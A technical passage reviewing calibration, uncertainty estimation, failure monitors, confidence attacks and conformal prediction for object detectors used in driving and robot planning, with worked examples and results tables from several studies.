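The YOLO models had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) at night than on clear days, even though they missed 64–75% of the people. ECE compares scores with precision, and the models' precision for people hardly changed. In the dark they mostly stopped detecting people who were hard to see, and ECE doesn't count people who aren't detected.

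Low-scoring boxes can also hide errors in the boxes that a planner receives. Suppose some night images contain 250 people and a detector returns 1,000 boxes. 900 boxes have an average score of 0.01, and 1% of them are correct. The other 100 have an average score of 0.85, and 75 are correct. The ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, which looks excellent. But a planner with a cutoff of 0.25 receives only the 100 high-scoring boxes, which find 75 of the 250 people and have scores that are 10 points too high on average. This effect probably contributes to the very low YOLO figures, because YOLO models return many weak candidates. Taylor and colleagues collected about 150 boxes per image from YOLOv8x with a cutoff of 0.001.

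The DETR figures are weak evidence about transformer detectors in general, because using the same learning rate and number of training rounds for all five detectors probably left DETR poorly trained. Even in clear weather, DETR had an ECE of 0.438 and an average precision of 28, while the other four had average precisions of 56–68.

The study attributes the losses to weather and light alone, but the country and the cameras also changed, and it tested no clear-weather images from ACDC. The small loss in fog suggests that the change of country mattered little, unless the foggy scenes were easier in other ways. Some of the figures for single classes are based on very few objects, such as the 22 trucks in the night images.

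Missed objects were also the main error when a detector was tested on images from a different place. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* tested a version of Faster R-CNN on images from BDD100K after training it on nuImages, a set of driving photographs from Boston and Singapore. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, the detector missed 58.1% of the objects, and 13.2% of its detections were false.

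### Cutoffs tuned on familiar images

Taylor and colleagues measured the drawbacks of recovering the missed objects. They took YOLOv8x as trained on COCO and chose score cutoffs using conformal risk control, which sets a cutoff from labelled images, so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average. DAWN is a set of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand.

| Test images | Images used to set the cutoff | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
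|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All four kinds of weather | 25% | – |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same weather | 19% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | Night | At most 20% | 43–117 |

A planner could not brake for 117 false alarms in every image. No cutoff could recover all the objects either, because 11–18% of them had no matching box even at a score of 0.001. Using separate cutoffs for different conditions also requires the car to identify its current conditions, and the weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not detect fog in camera images.

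Taylor and colleagues got a different answer with another goal, in which the user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The best rule is then to keep a box if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). This is another form of the expected-cost threshold from braking decisions. With λ fixed, using a separate cutoff for each kind of weather changed the total cost by no more than 3% in either direction, so the old cutoff was still close to the best available compromise. The detector missed more objects at night mainly because it could no longer distinguish them from the background.

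To apply this rule to each box, they trained a model that estimates the probability that a box is real from its score, its position, the class probabilities and other detector outputs. On familiar BDD100K images, the ECE was only 0.11 percentage points. On DAWN fog images, however, 17% of the boxes with estimated probabilities near 9.1%, the cutoff for λ = 10, were real. The system therefore behaves as if λ were about 5 and would discard real objects that the user wanted to keep. Here the shift made the probabilities too low, so a general rule of lowering scores in bad weather would have made the error worse.

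### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A common measure of how much the networks in an ensemble disagree is

epistemic uncertainty = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is each network's list of class probabilities and H is entropy. The result is zero when two networks both give pedestrian and cyclist 0.5 each, and 1 bit when one gives pedestrian a probability of 1 and the other gives cyclist a probability of 1. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as training and running one.

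Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but many modern detectors contain no dropout layers. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* instead uses skip connections, which most of them have. A skip connection carries a layer's input x past a block of layers F and adds it to the block's output. The method switches whole blocks off at random:

x_next = x + (b / q) × F(x)

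The number b is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. If q is 0.8, the network skips the block in one run out of five and multiplies its contribution by 1.25 in the other four, so the average contribution stays the same. A program then matches the boxes from all the runs and averages their class probabilities.

With 20 runs and otherwise identical settings, this method gave RT-DETR a lower ECE than Monte Carlo dropout (0.073 against 0.088), but also a lower average precision (46.3 against 48.4). The benefit over an ordinary detector is unclear because the comparison does not include the same detectors run once without random changes. The study also measures the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

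The study tested whether the measured uncertainty rises when the detector starts to fail, using COCO-O, a set of images in unfamiliar styles and conditions. These are the changes from ordinary COCO images, measured with Monte Carlo dropout. The newer method gave similar results.

| Detector | Accuracy, bad weather | Entropy, bad weather | Accuracy, tattoos | Entropy, tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
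| Faster R-CNN | −38% | +38% | −76% | +97% |
| YOLOv8x | −17% | +9% | −69% | +22% |
| RT-DETR | −12% | +1% | −69% | +33% |

A planner that monitored RT-DETR's entropy would have detected almost no change in bad weather. Faster R-CNN's entropy formula differs from that of the other two detectors, so the comparison is rough. But all three average entropy only over reported boxes, so an object missed in every run is not counted.

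The running time grows in proportion to the number of runs. Taylor and colleagues' laptop took about 0.16 seconds to process one large image with YOLOv8x, so 20 runs would take about 3.2 seconds. A car at 10 m/s travels about 32 m in that time. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, and so would limiting the random changes to late layers, because the program could then compute the earlier layers only once.

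*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) treats a detection as if it were correct and calculates how much training on it would change the network's weights. A large change suggests that the network has not learned such objects well. A small model, trained on labelled detections, converts these measurements into a probability that the detection is correct. On ordinary test images, this method separated true from false detections better than Monte Carlo dropout, with a similar amount of computation, and combining several measures worked better still. The small model is trained on familiar data, so like any other correction it needs checking when conditions change.

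Ensembles can also be badly overconfident about where an object is. Taylor and colleagues cite a test on COCO in which an ensemble's intervals were meant to contain 90% of the true boxes but contained only 21%.

### A monitor for missed people

A second network can help detect when the detector has missed someone. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled images. Their monitor converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. They trained it on COCO images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone, so that a large angle signals a probable miss.

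On familiar COCO images, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. Among the images that the monitor accepted as safe, it found 84.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best older method in the comparison that used only the detector's features reached 65.5%. The monitor improves the rate by rejecting images in which the detector does badly. It doesn't find any more people, and the car still has to do something when an image is rejected.

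The monitor's advantage shrank in unfamiliar conditions. Across the six COCO-O categories, YOLOv8 found on average 34.2% of the people in images that the monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in images accepted by a much simpler method that measures the distance to familiar training images. In bad weather the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%. YOLOv8 missed 88% of the people in the tattoo images that the monitor accepted, so a monitor trained on one set of failures can evidently overlook others.

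### Objects of no known class

A softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the object classes on its list. If a detector picks up a fallen mattress, which is not on the list, the probabilities can only show which listed class it resembles most. Logits of 3 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 0, −2 and −3 give the same probabilities, even though the evidence for every class is much weaker.

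An unknown object, such as a mattress when the detector has no mattress class, tends to get either a wrong label or no detection at all. A detector with a background class or independent sigmoids can score every object class low for the mattress, and the score cutoff then removes the detection.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* treats whether each detected object is known as a separate yes-or-no question. If the object is known with probability 0.6, the pedestrian probability in the example becomes 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.50, and the planner has a probability of 0.4 for "unknown". The planner also needs a cost for hitting an unknown object, which could be a plastic bag or a concrete block.

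One way to answer the question is the energy score:

E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy E is −3.17 for the first set of logits above and −0.17 for the second. Lower energy means the object looks more like the training data, and this score keeps the information that softmax removes. It takes almost no computation but requires the raw logits, which most detection software discards.

*Out-of-distribution Object Detection through Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared several scores on Faster R-CNN. The table gives the percentage chance that a detection in an unfamiliar image is scored as more suspicious than one in a familiar image. Guessing would give 50. Pascal VOC is a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes.

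| Method | Trained on BDD100K | Trained on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector score | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Energy score | 77.5 | 83.7 |
| VOS | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| VOS with randomly varied weights | 87.3 | 88.8 |

Monte Carlo dropout did little better than the ordinary score. The energy score, which takes almost no extra computation, beat both by a wide margin. VOS trains the detector with artificial unknown objects generated in the network's feature space. Randomly varying the network's weights improved VOS by at most 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

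These figures overstate how well a detector copes with unknown objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that this benchmark scores only the boxes the detector reports. In one of the benchmark's test sets, the driving detector reported no boxes in 59% of the images, so those images had no effect on the result. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images also contained people, a known class.

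Montoya and colleagues removed such images by hand and counted how many labelled unknown objects each method found. They tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR with a range of scores. When the unknown objects resembled known classes, as a zebra resembles a horse, the methods correctly flagged about 14% of them on average. They flagged 3–9% of the least similar objects, depending on the type of score. The detectors ignored most of the rest. They located similar objects more easily but were more likely to give them a known label.

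The lowest figures come from a driving detector tested on general photographs whose labels include things like spoons and glasses, so they aren't estimates of how often a car would overlook debris on a road. A lower cutoff would also produce more candidate boxes, but even a better uncertainty score can't flag an object that has no box.

### Attacks that leave the label unchanged

The best-known attacks on image classifiers make small, deliberate changes to an image that change the network's label, but some keep the label and change only the confidence. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes a 2021 attack, ACE, that lowered an image classifier's confidence when it was right and raised it when it was wrong. ACE worked against ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as well as ordinary softmax scores. The 2026 study did the same to models that answer questions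 about images, without changing any of their answers. It used a separate attack against each confidence measure, and no measure remained both informative and robust.

Such an attack can make a planner drive on when it should brake, or brake when it should drive on. Suppose a planner brakes when the probability of a person exceeds 0.01, and the detector gives an object a 0.95 probability of being a bag and 0.03 of being a person. If the attack lowers the probability of a person to 0.005, the car drives on. A planner that received only the label "bag" would have driven on anyway, so here the attack removes the benefit of passing on probabilities. If the attack instead raises the probability of a person from 0.001 to 0.02, the car brakes for a bag, which a planner using only labels would not do, so passing on probabilities gives an attacker a new way to stop a car without changing any label.

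Combining repeated views can compound the effect of an attack. If an attack halves the odds of "person" in every image, multiplying the evidence from ten images reduces the odds by a factor of 1,024. Averaging the evidence keeps the bias roughly the same as in a single image.

Defences have achieved little that a planner could rely on:

- **Training on altered images.** *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) generates images that a classifier labels correctly but with low confidence, and adds them to the training data. It addresses underconfidence, which ordinary training against attacks neglects.
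- **Detecting the attack.** *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) warns that methods which catch a fixed attack often fail once the attacker knows how they work.
- **Mathematical guarantees.** Existing guarantees mostly promise that the label will stay the same under small changes. *CalCErt* (2026) points out that confidence can still become arbitrarily wrong, and takes a first step towards certifying calibration, for medical images.

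The supplier of a model can also be the attacker. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can train a model to give falsely low confidence on a chosen group of cases while keeping its accuracy high, and then use the low confidence as an excuse to refuse people a service in those cases. As a defence, it proposes auditing the model's calibration error, with cryptography to keep the model secret. The audit works only if its test data include the targeted cases.

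These studies concern classifiers and vision-language models. They do not measure how much such an attack would change the behaviour of a planner that uses an object detector.

### Acting when the probabilities are suspect

A downstream model can widen the probabilities by mixing them with a broader distribution:

p′ = (1 − ε) × p + ε × r

The number ε is the chance that the detector's output is worthless, and r is the class distribution the planner would use without it. Mixing r into the detector's output with weight ε takes almost no computation, but it can make a planner far too cautious. Suppose the classes are bag, box and person, r gives each a third, and the car brakes when the probability of a person exceeds 0.0099. An ε of just 3% then makes the car brake for every object, even one that the detector classifies as a bag with probability 1. If people make up 5% of objects on that road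 and r reflects this, ε can reach almost 20% before that happens. So r should come from local class frequencies where they are known.

Widening the probabilities also doesn't help with confident errors if ε depends on the detector's own uncertainty, as the traffic-light tests in Perception-Based Beliefs showed. A separate signal, such as a fog sensor or a monitor like the one from Zimmermann and colleagues, is a better basis for choosing ε. Widening can't help when the detector misses an object, because there are no probabilities to widen.

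A laser scanner or radar can help there because it can detect that something occupies the road without identifying its class. Suppose the camera misses 30% of objects at night and the radar misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 3% of objects. But if heavy snow stops both sensors from working 5% of the time, both will miss at least 5%, however good each is otherwise. The drawbacks are the extra hardware and computation, and more false alarms if either sensor alone can make the car brake.

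The remaining option is to act more cautiously. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so if darkness halves the distance at which the detector finds people, the car must slow to 1/√2, or 71%, of its old speed to stop within that distance. The journey then takes 41% longer. This calculation ignores reaction time and assumes that the detector finds people eventually, which is not a safe assumption given the night-time recall figures.

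Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two stronger responses to an alarm: a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, or a request to a human operator. A stopped car can itself be a hazard, and an operator needs time to understand the scene. Frequent alarms make both responses impractical. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real miss.

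## Can errors be bounded without trusting the probabilities?

Conformal prediction can limit how often a detector's output leaves out the right answer, even if its scores are badly calibrated. It replaces the class probabilities with a prediction set, which is a list of labels or a region of the image that contains the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The limit holds on average over many cases, not for each object, and it requires labelled examples from the conditions in which the detector will work. In the main robot experiment, planning with these sets at a 90% target raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 97%, but made the trips nearly 50% longer.

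### Building a prediction set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how wrong the model was about a case. With class probabilities, a simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the true class.
2. Compute this score for n labelled cases that the model has not trained on, called calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. This score is the quantile q.
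4. For a new case, return every label whose score would be q or less.

Suppose a detector gave the true classes of nine labelled road users probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, α is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.70. The prediction set for a new object contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30:

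| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Signpost | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Pedestrian |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Pedestrian, cyclist |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | All three |

If the new object comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the object's true class. This holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model has higher scores, which lead to a higher quantile and larger sets.

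Higher coverage requires more labelled cases. With nine calibration scores, 90% coverage uses the score at position 9, and the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.10. Coverage of 95% would require a score at position 10, which doesn't exist, so the set must contain every class. A useful 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

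### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets a user might have collected. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that it doesn't hold for every new image or every calibration set. With 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across calibration sets. A stricter version uses a higher quantile, so that the user's own calibration set gives the desired coverage with, for example, 90% probability.

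The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Calibrating on daytime images and then using the detector at night breaks this condition, and the detectors tested in the dark show how much can change. Video can break it too, because repeated frames of the same cyclist are not separate cases.

Good average coverage can also hide poor coverage of a rare class. Suppose a test contains 950 cars and 50 cyclists, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 940 of the cars and 10 of the cyclists. Overall coverage is 95%, but coverage of cyclists is 20%.

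Class-conditional conformal prediction fixes this by computing a separate quantile for each class from that class's calibration cases. If the quantile for cyclists is 0.95, the set includes "cyclist" whenever its probability is at least 0.05. The coverage guarantee then holds for each class separately, but the sets are larger and the method needs enough labelled cyclists. Even then, coverage could be poor for distant cyclists at dusk. Andéol and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions.

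### Boxes, labels and missed objects

For a bounding box, the score can be the error in one coordinate, and the quantile becomes a margin around the predicted box. A fixed margin is too wide for clear objects and may be too narrow for blurred ones. Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, therefore divided each error by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty, then multiplied the quantile by each new box's estimate. The guarantee still holds if the estimates are poor, because the method scales calibration boxes and new boxes in the same way.

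They tested both kinds of margin on KITTI, BDD100K and CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Coverage is the share of true boxes that lie entirely within the enlarged box, and overlap is the IoU between the two:

| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | Overlap, fixed | Overlap, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
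| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

The error rate α was 0.1 for each of a box's four coordinates separately. These error rates can add up to 0.4, so the guarantee for a whole box is only 60%. A 90% guarantee would require an α of 0.025 per coordinate and wider margins.

Ries and colleagues trained the detector on BDD100K and tested it on CODA, which they present as a test of distribution shift. They also calibrated the margins on CODA images, so the guarantee should hold on that dataset. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when the calibration images come from a different dataset from the test images.

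For labels, two methods were compared on KITTI, with a target of including the true class 99% of the time. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add classes in order of falling probability until the total reaches a calibrated limit, and averaged 3.46 labels per object. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) also penalise long lists, and averaged 1.77. Both included the true class more than 99.8% of the time. The detector's top label alone was right more than 99% of the time, so one label per object would have met the target.

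They then combined the two steps by giving each box the widest margin required by any class in its label set. With scaled margins, box coverage was 76% and overlap was 76.7%. Halving α to 0.05 raised coverage to 88% and lowered overlap to 70.2%.

These calculations leave out objects that the detector missed. Andéol and colleagues' method, SeqCRC, addresses them first by calibrating the score cutoff, and then calibrates the margins and label sets for the boxes that remain. It uses conformal risk control, as Taylor and colleagues did for score cutoffs, to limit an average loss instead of the share of sets that miss the truth. If each image has a loss L between 0 and 1, the method chooses the least cautious setting for which

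(L_1 + … + L_n + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. In the first step, the loss depends only on whether there are at least as many boxes as real objects, so three boxes on a tree would count as finding three pedestrians.

Position enters in the second step, which matches each real object to its nearest predicted box. "Nearest" can refer to position, to class probabilities or to a mixture of the two, and this choice had a large effect. The table gives results for DETR on COCO, with target error rates of 5% each for boxes and labels:

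| Matching | Boxes per image | Enlargement of box sides | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 26.4 | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| By class probabilities | 26.4 | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| By both | 26.4 | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

The tightest boxes and the shortest label lists came from different matching rules, so a user can't have both. SeqCRC also does not limit false detections. A planner that received 26 boxes per image with almost nine possible labels each would probably find few safe actions.

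### Planning with a map of possible labels

The simplest way for a planner to use conformal prediction is to enlarge obstacles. In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) fit an ellipse to each obstacle's sensor readings. The conformal score is the factor by which the ellipse must grow to contain the obstacle's true outline. The guarantee applies to each obstacle separately, so with ten obstacles and 95% coverage, the chance that all ten ellipses are large enough could be as low as 50%.

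Another difficulty is that a robot's actions change what it sees. If the robot stayed on open ground while collecting the calibration images, and a new planner sends it behind trees, the old and new images are not exchangeable.

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, deal with both problems by treating a whole environment as one case. Their robot fuses its images into a semantic map, which holds class probabilities for each cell of a grid. The score for an environment is the worst error anywhere on the map:

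s = max over all paths, times and observed cells of (1 − probability of the cell's true label)

The score accounts for the worst path, so the guarantee holds whichever path the planner chooses. In a new environment, each cell's prediction set contains every label whose predicted probability is at least 1 − q. The planner assumes each cell has the label in its set that requires the robot to keep the greatest distance. If the planner finds no path to the goal, the robot moves towards cells with several possible labels to get a better view, and then plans again.

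Each simulated environment measured 70 by 25 m and contained a car, a truck, a person and nine trees. The robot had to stay 4 m from the person, 2 m from the truck, 1 m from the car and 0.5 m from trees. Sundarsingh and colleagues used 50 environments for calibration and 61 for testing. They compared their planner with one that used only each cell's top label and another that added labels in order of probability until the map's uncorrected probabilities reached the target.

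| Planner | Target | Every set correct | Successful trips | Path length | Share spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m | 19.0% |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m | 18.5% |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m | 11.2% |
| Uncorrected probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m | 8.2% |
| Uncorrected probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m | 4.7% |
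| Uncorrected probabilities | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m | 5.0% |
| Top label | – | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m | – |

Most failures of the other two planners involved partly hidden objects. In one example, trees hid part of a person, and the map's most probable label for that cell was "tree". The top-label planner took the robot too close before the map showed the person. The conformal set contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot kept its distance.

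Calibration mainly helped with choosing the right target. The conformal planner with an 85% target and the uncorrected one with a 95% target had the same average path length and similar success rates. But a user who set the uncorrected planner's target to 90% got 77%, and could not have seen the shortfall from the probabilities alone.

The guarantee relies on several approximations. For example, the score should cover every possible path, but Sundarsingh and colleagues sampled ten per environment. With a 90% target, sampling 1, 5, 10 or 20 paths gave success rates of 97%, 89%, 97% and 100%. They also used the stricter guarantee for a fixed calibration set. With 50 environments and a 95% target, that guarantee requires using the highest of the 50 scores as the threshold, so a single odd environment could make every prediction set larger.

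The proof also assumes that the robot's position is known exactly, that its sensor covers all directions and that every object in range produces a reading. The simulated camera covered only 90 degrees, but this caused no failures. The method would treat an object that produced no reading as free space, so it doesn't protect against complete misses.

The researchers then changed the number and position of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn, without recalibrating. Changing the trees had a larger effect than changing the light. Overall, the share of environments with every set correct fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, and the share of successful trips fell from 96.7% to 93.4%. The success rate was still above the 90% target, but the guarantee no longer applied.

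They also ran a real robot with the simulator's calibration data. They report path lengths of 24.4, 24.9 and 25.8 m for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, but no success rates. Fifty calibration environments are too few for a 99% guarantee, unless every set contains every label.

### Reducing excess caution

In the robot experiment, trips succeeded more often than the target rate because a wrong label far from the path does no harm. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* that safety doesn't require the prediction set to contain the truth. If an oncoming car ends up further away than any position in its prediction set, the set is wrong, but every manoeuvre it allowed is still safe.

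Bao and colleagues' method, DISC, calibrates the set of safe actions directly. For each labelled case, it finds the lowest level of caution at which every permitted action would have been safe, then takes a quantile of these levels. They prove that all the permitted actions are safe with probability at least 1 − α, and that DISC permits every action the standard method permits, and possibly more.

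In a simulated collision-avoidance test with a 90% target, a car had to keep a minimum distance from a moving obstacle at each of ten time steps. The standard method based on prediction sets never found a permitted manoeuvre. DISC often found one, but it sometimes returned an empty set.

Bao and colleagues also applied DISC to YOLOv11n on COCO photographs. The task was to keep enough of the highest-scoring boxes that at least one had the right class and covered at least 60% of a given object. With a 90% target, DISC kept 12 boxes on average and succeeded for 90.0% of objects. A standard method, which bounds the error for all possible cutoffs at once, kept 83 boxes and succeeded for 95.2%. DISC's guarantee assumes that the detector's full list includes a suitable box.

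Another way to reduce caution is to learn where wide margins are needed. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to set a robot's distance from obstacles according to features such as the width of a passage. They simulated laser-scanner faults, hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's position. Without a conformal margin, the robot succeeded in 78% of trials. A fixed margin raised the success rate to 87.8% but made paths 12.2% longer. The learned margin raised it to 91.5% and made paths only 4.5% longer.

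A learned score keeps the guarantee if the calibration data are separate from the training data and the quantile is exact. For image classification, Kumar and colleagues instead averaged several scores around the quantile, most of them below it, so the standard proof no longer applies. Coverage on the five datasets was 88.0–89.9%, below the 90% target.

In object detection, the coverage target was deliberately set lower for large objects. Coverage was 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones. The lower target is a poor choice for driving, because the largest boxes often belong to the nearest objects.

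### Sets and expected costs

A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels is more likely, and the expected-cost rule needs that information. In the example with nine road users, an object with probabilities of 0.65 for pedestrian and 0.35 for cyclist would get the same set if the two numbers were swapped. The set also leaves out every class with a probability below 0.30, so in the earlier braking example, a car that used only the set would ignore a 0.05 probability of a person and drive on, although braking has the lower expected cost.

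The coverage guarantee alone gives a weak limit on the expected loss. If hitting a person has a loss of 100 and a car drives on whenever the set leaves out "person", collisions add at most 100 × α to the average loss per object. With 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and the limit is 10, compared with at most 1 for always braking. Class-conditional coverage gives a tighter limit when people are rare. If people make up 5% of objects and the sets contain "person" for 90% of those people, the limit falls to 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

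Whether a prediction set is enough depends on the planner's goal. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) notes that a planner with calibrated probabilities minimises its expected loss by using the full distribution. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers a planner that aims for the best result it can secure with probability at least 1 − α. It proves that prediction sets contain all the information such a planner needs, if they are designed with the planner's losses in mind. The planner then chooses the action with the best worst case over the labels in the set.

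A planner can also combine the class probabilities with an error guarantee. DISC's guarantee covers all the permitted actions at once, so the planner can choose among them in any way, including by expected cost. If the class probabilities are wrong, the car may pick an inefficient manoeuvre, but the limit on unsafe ones still holds.
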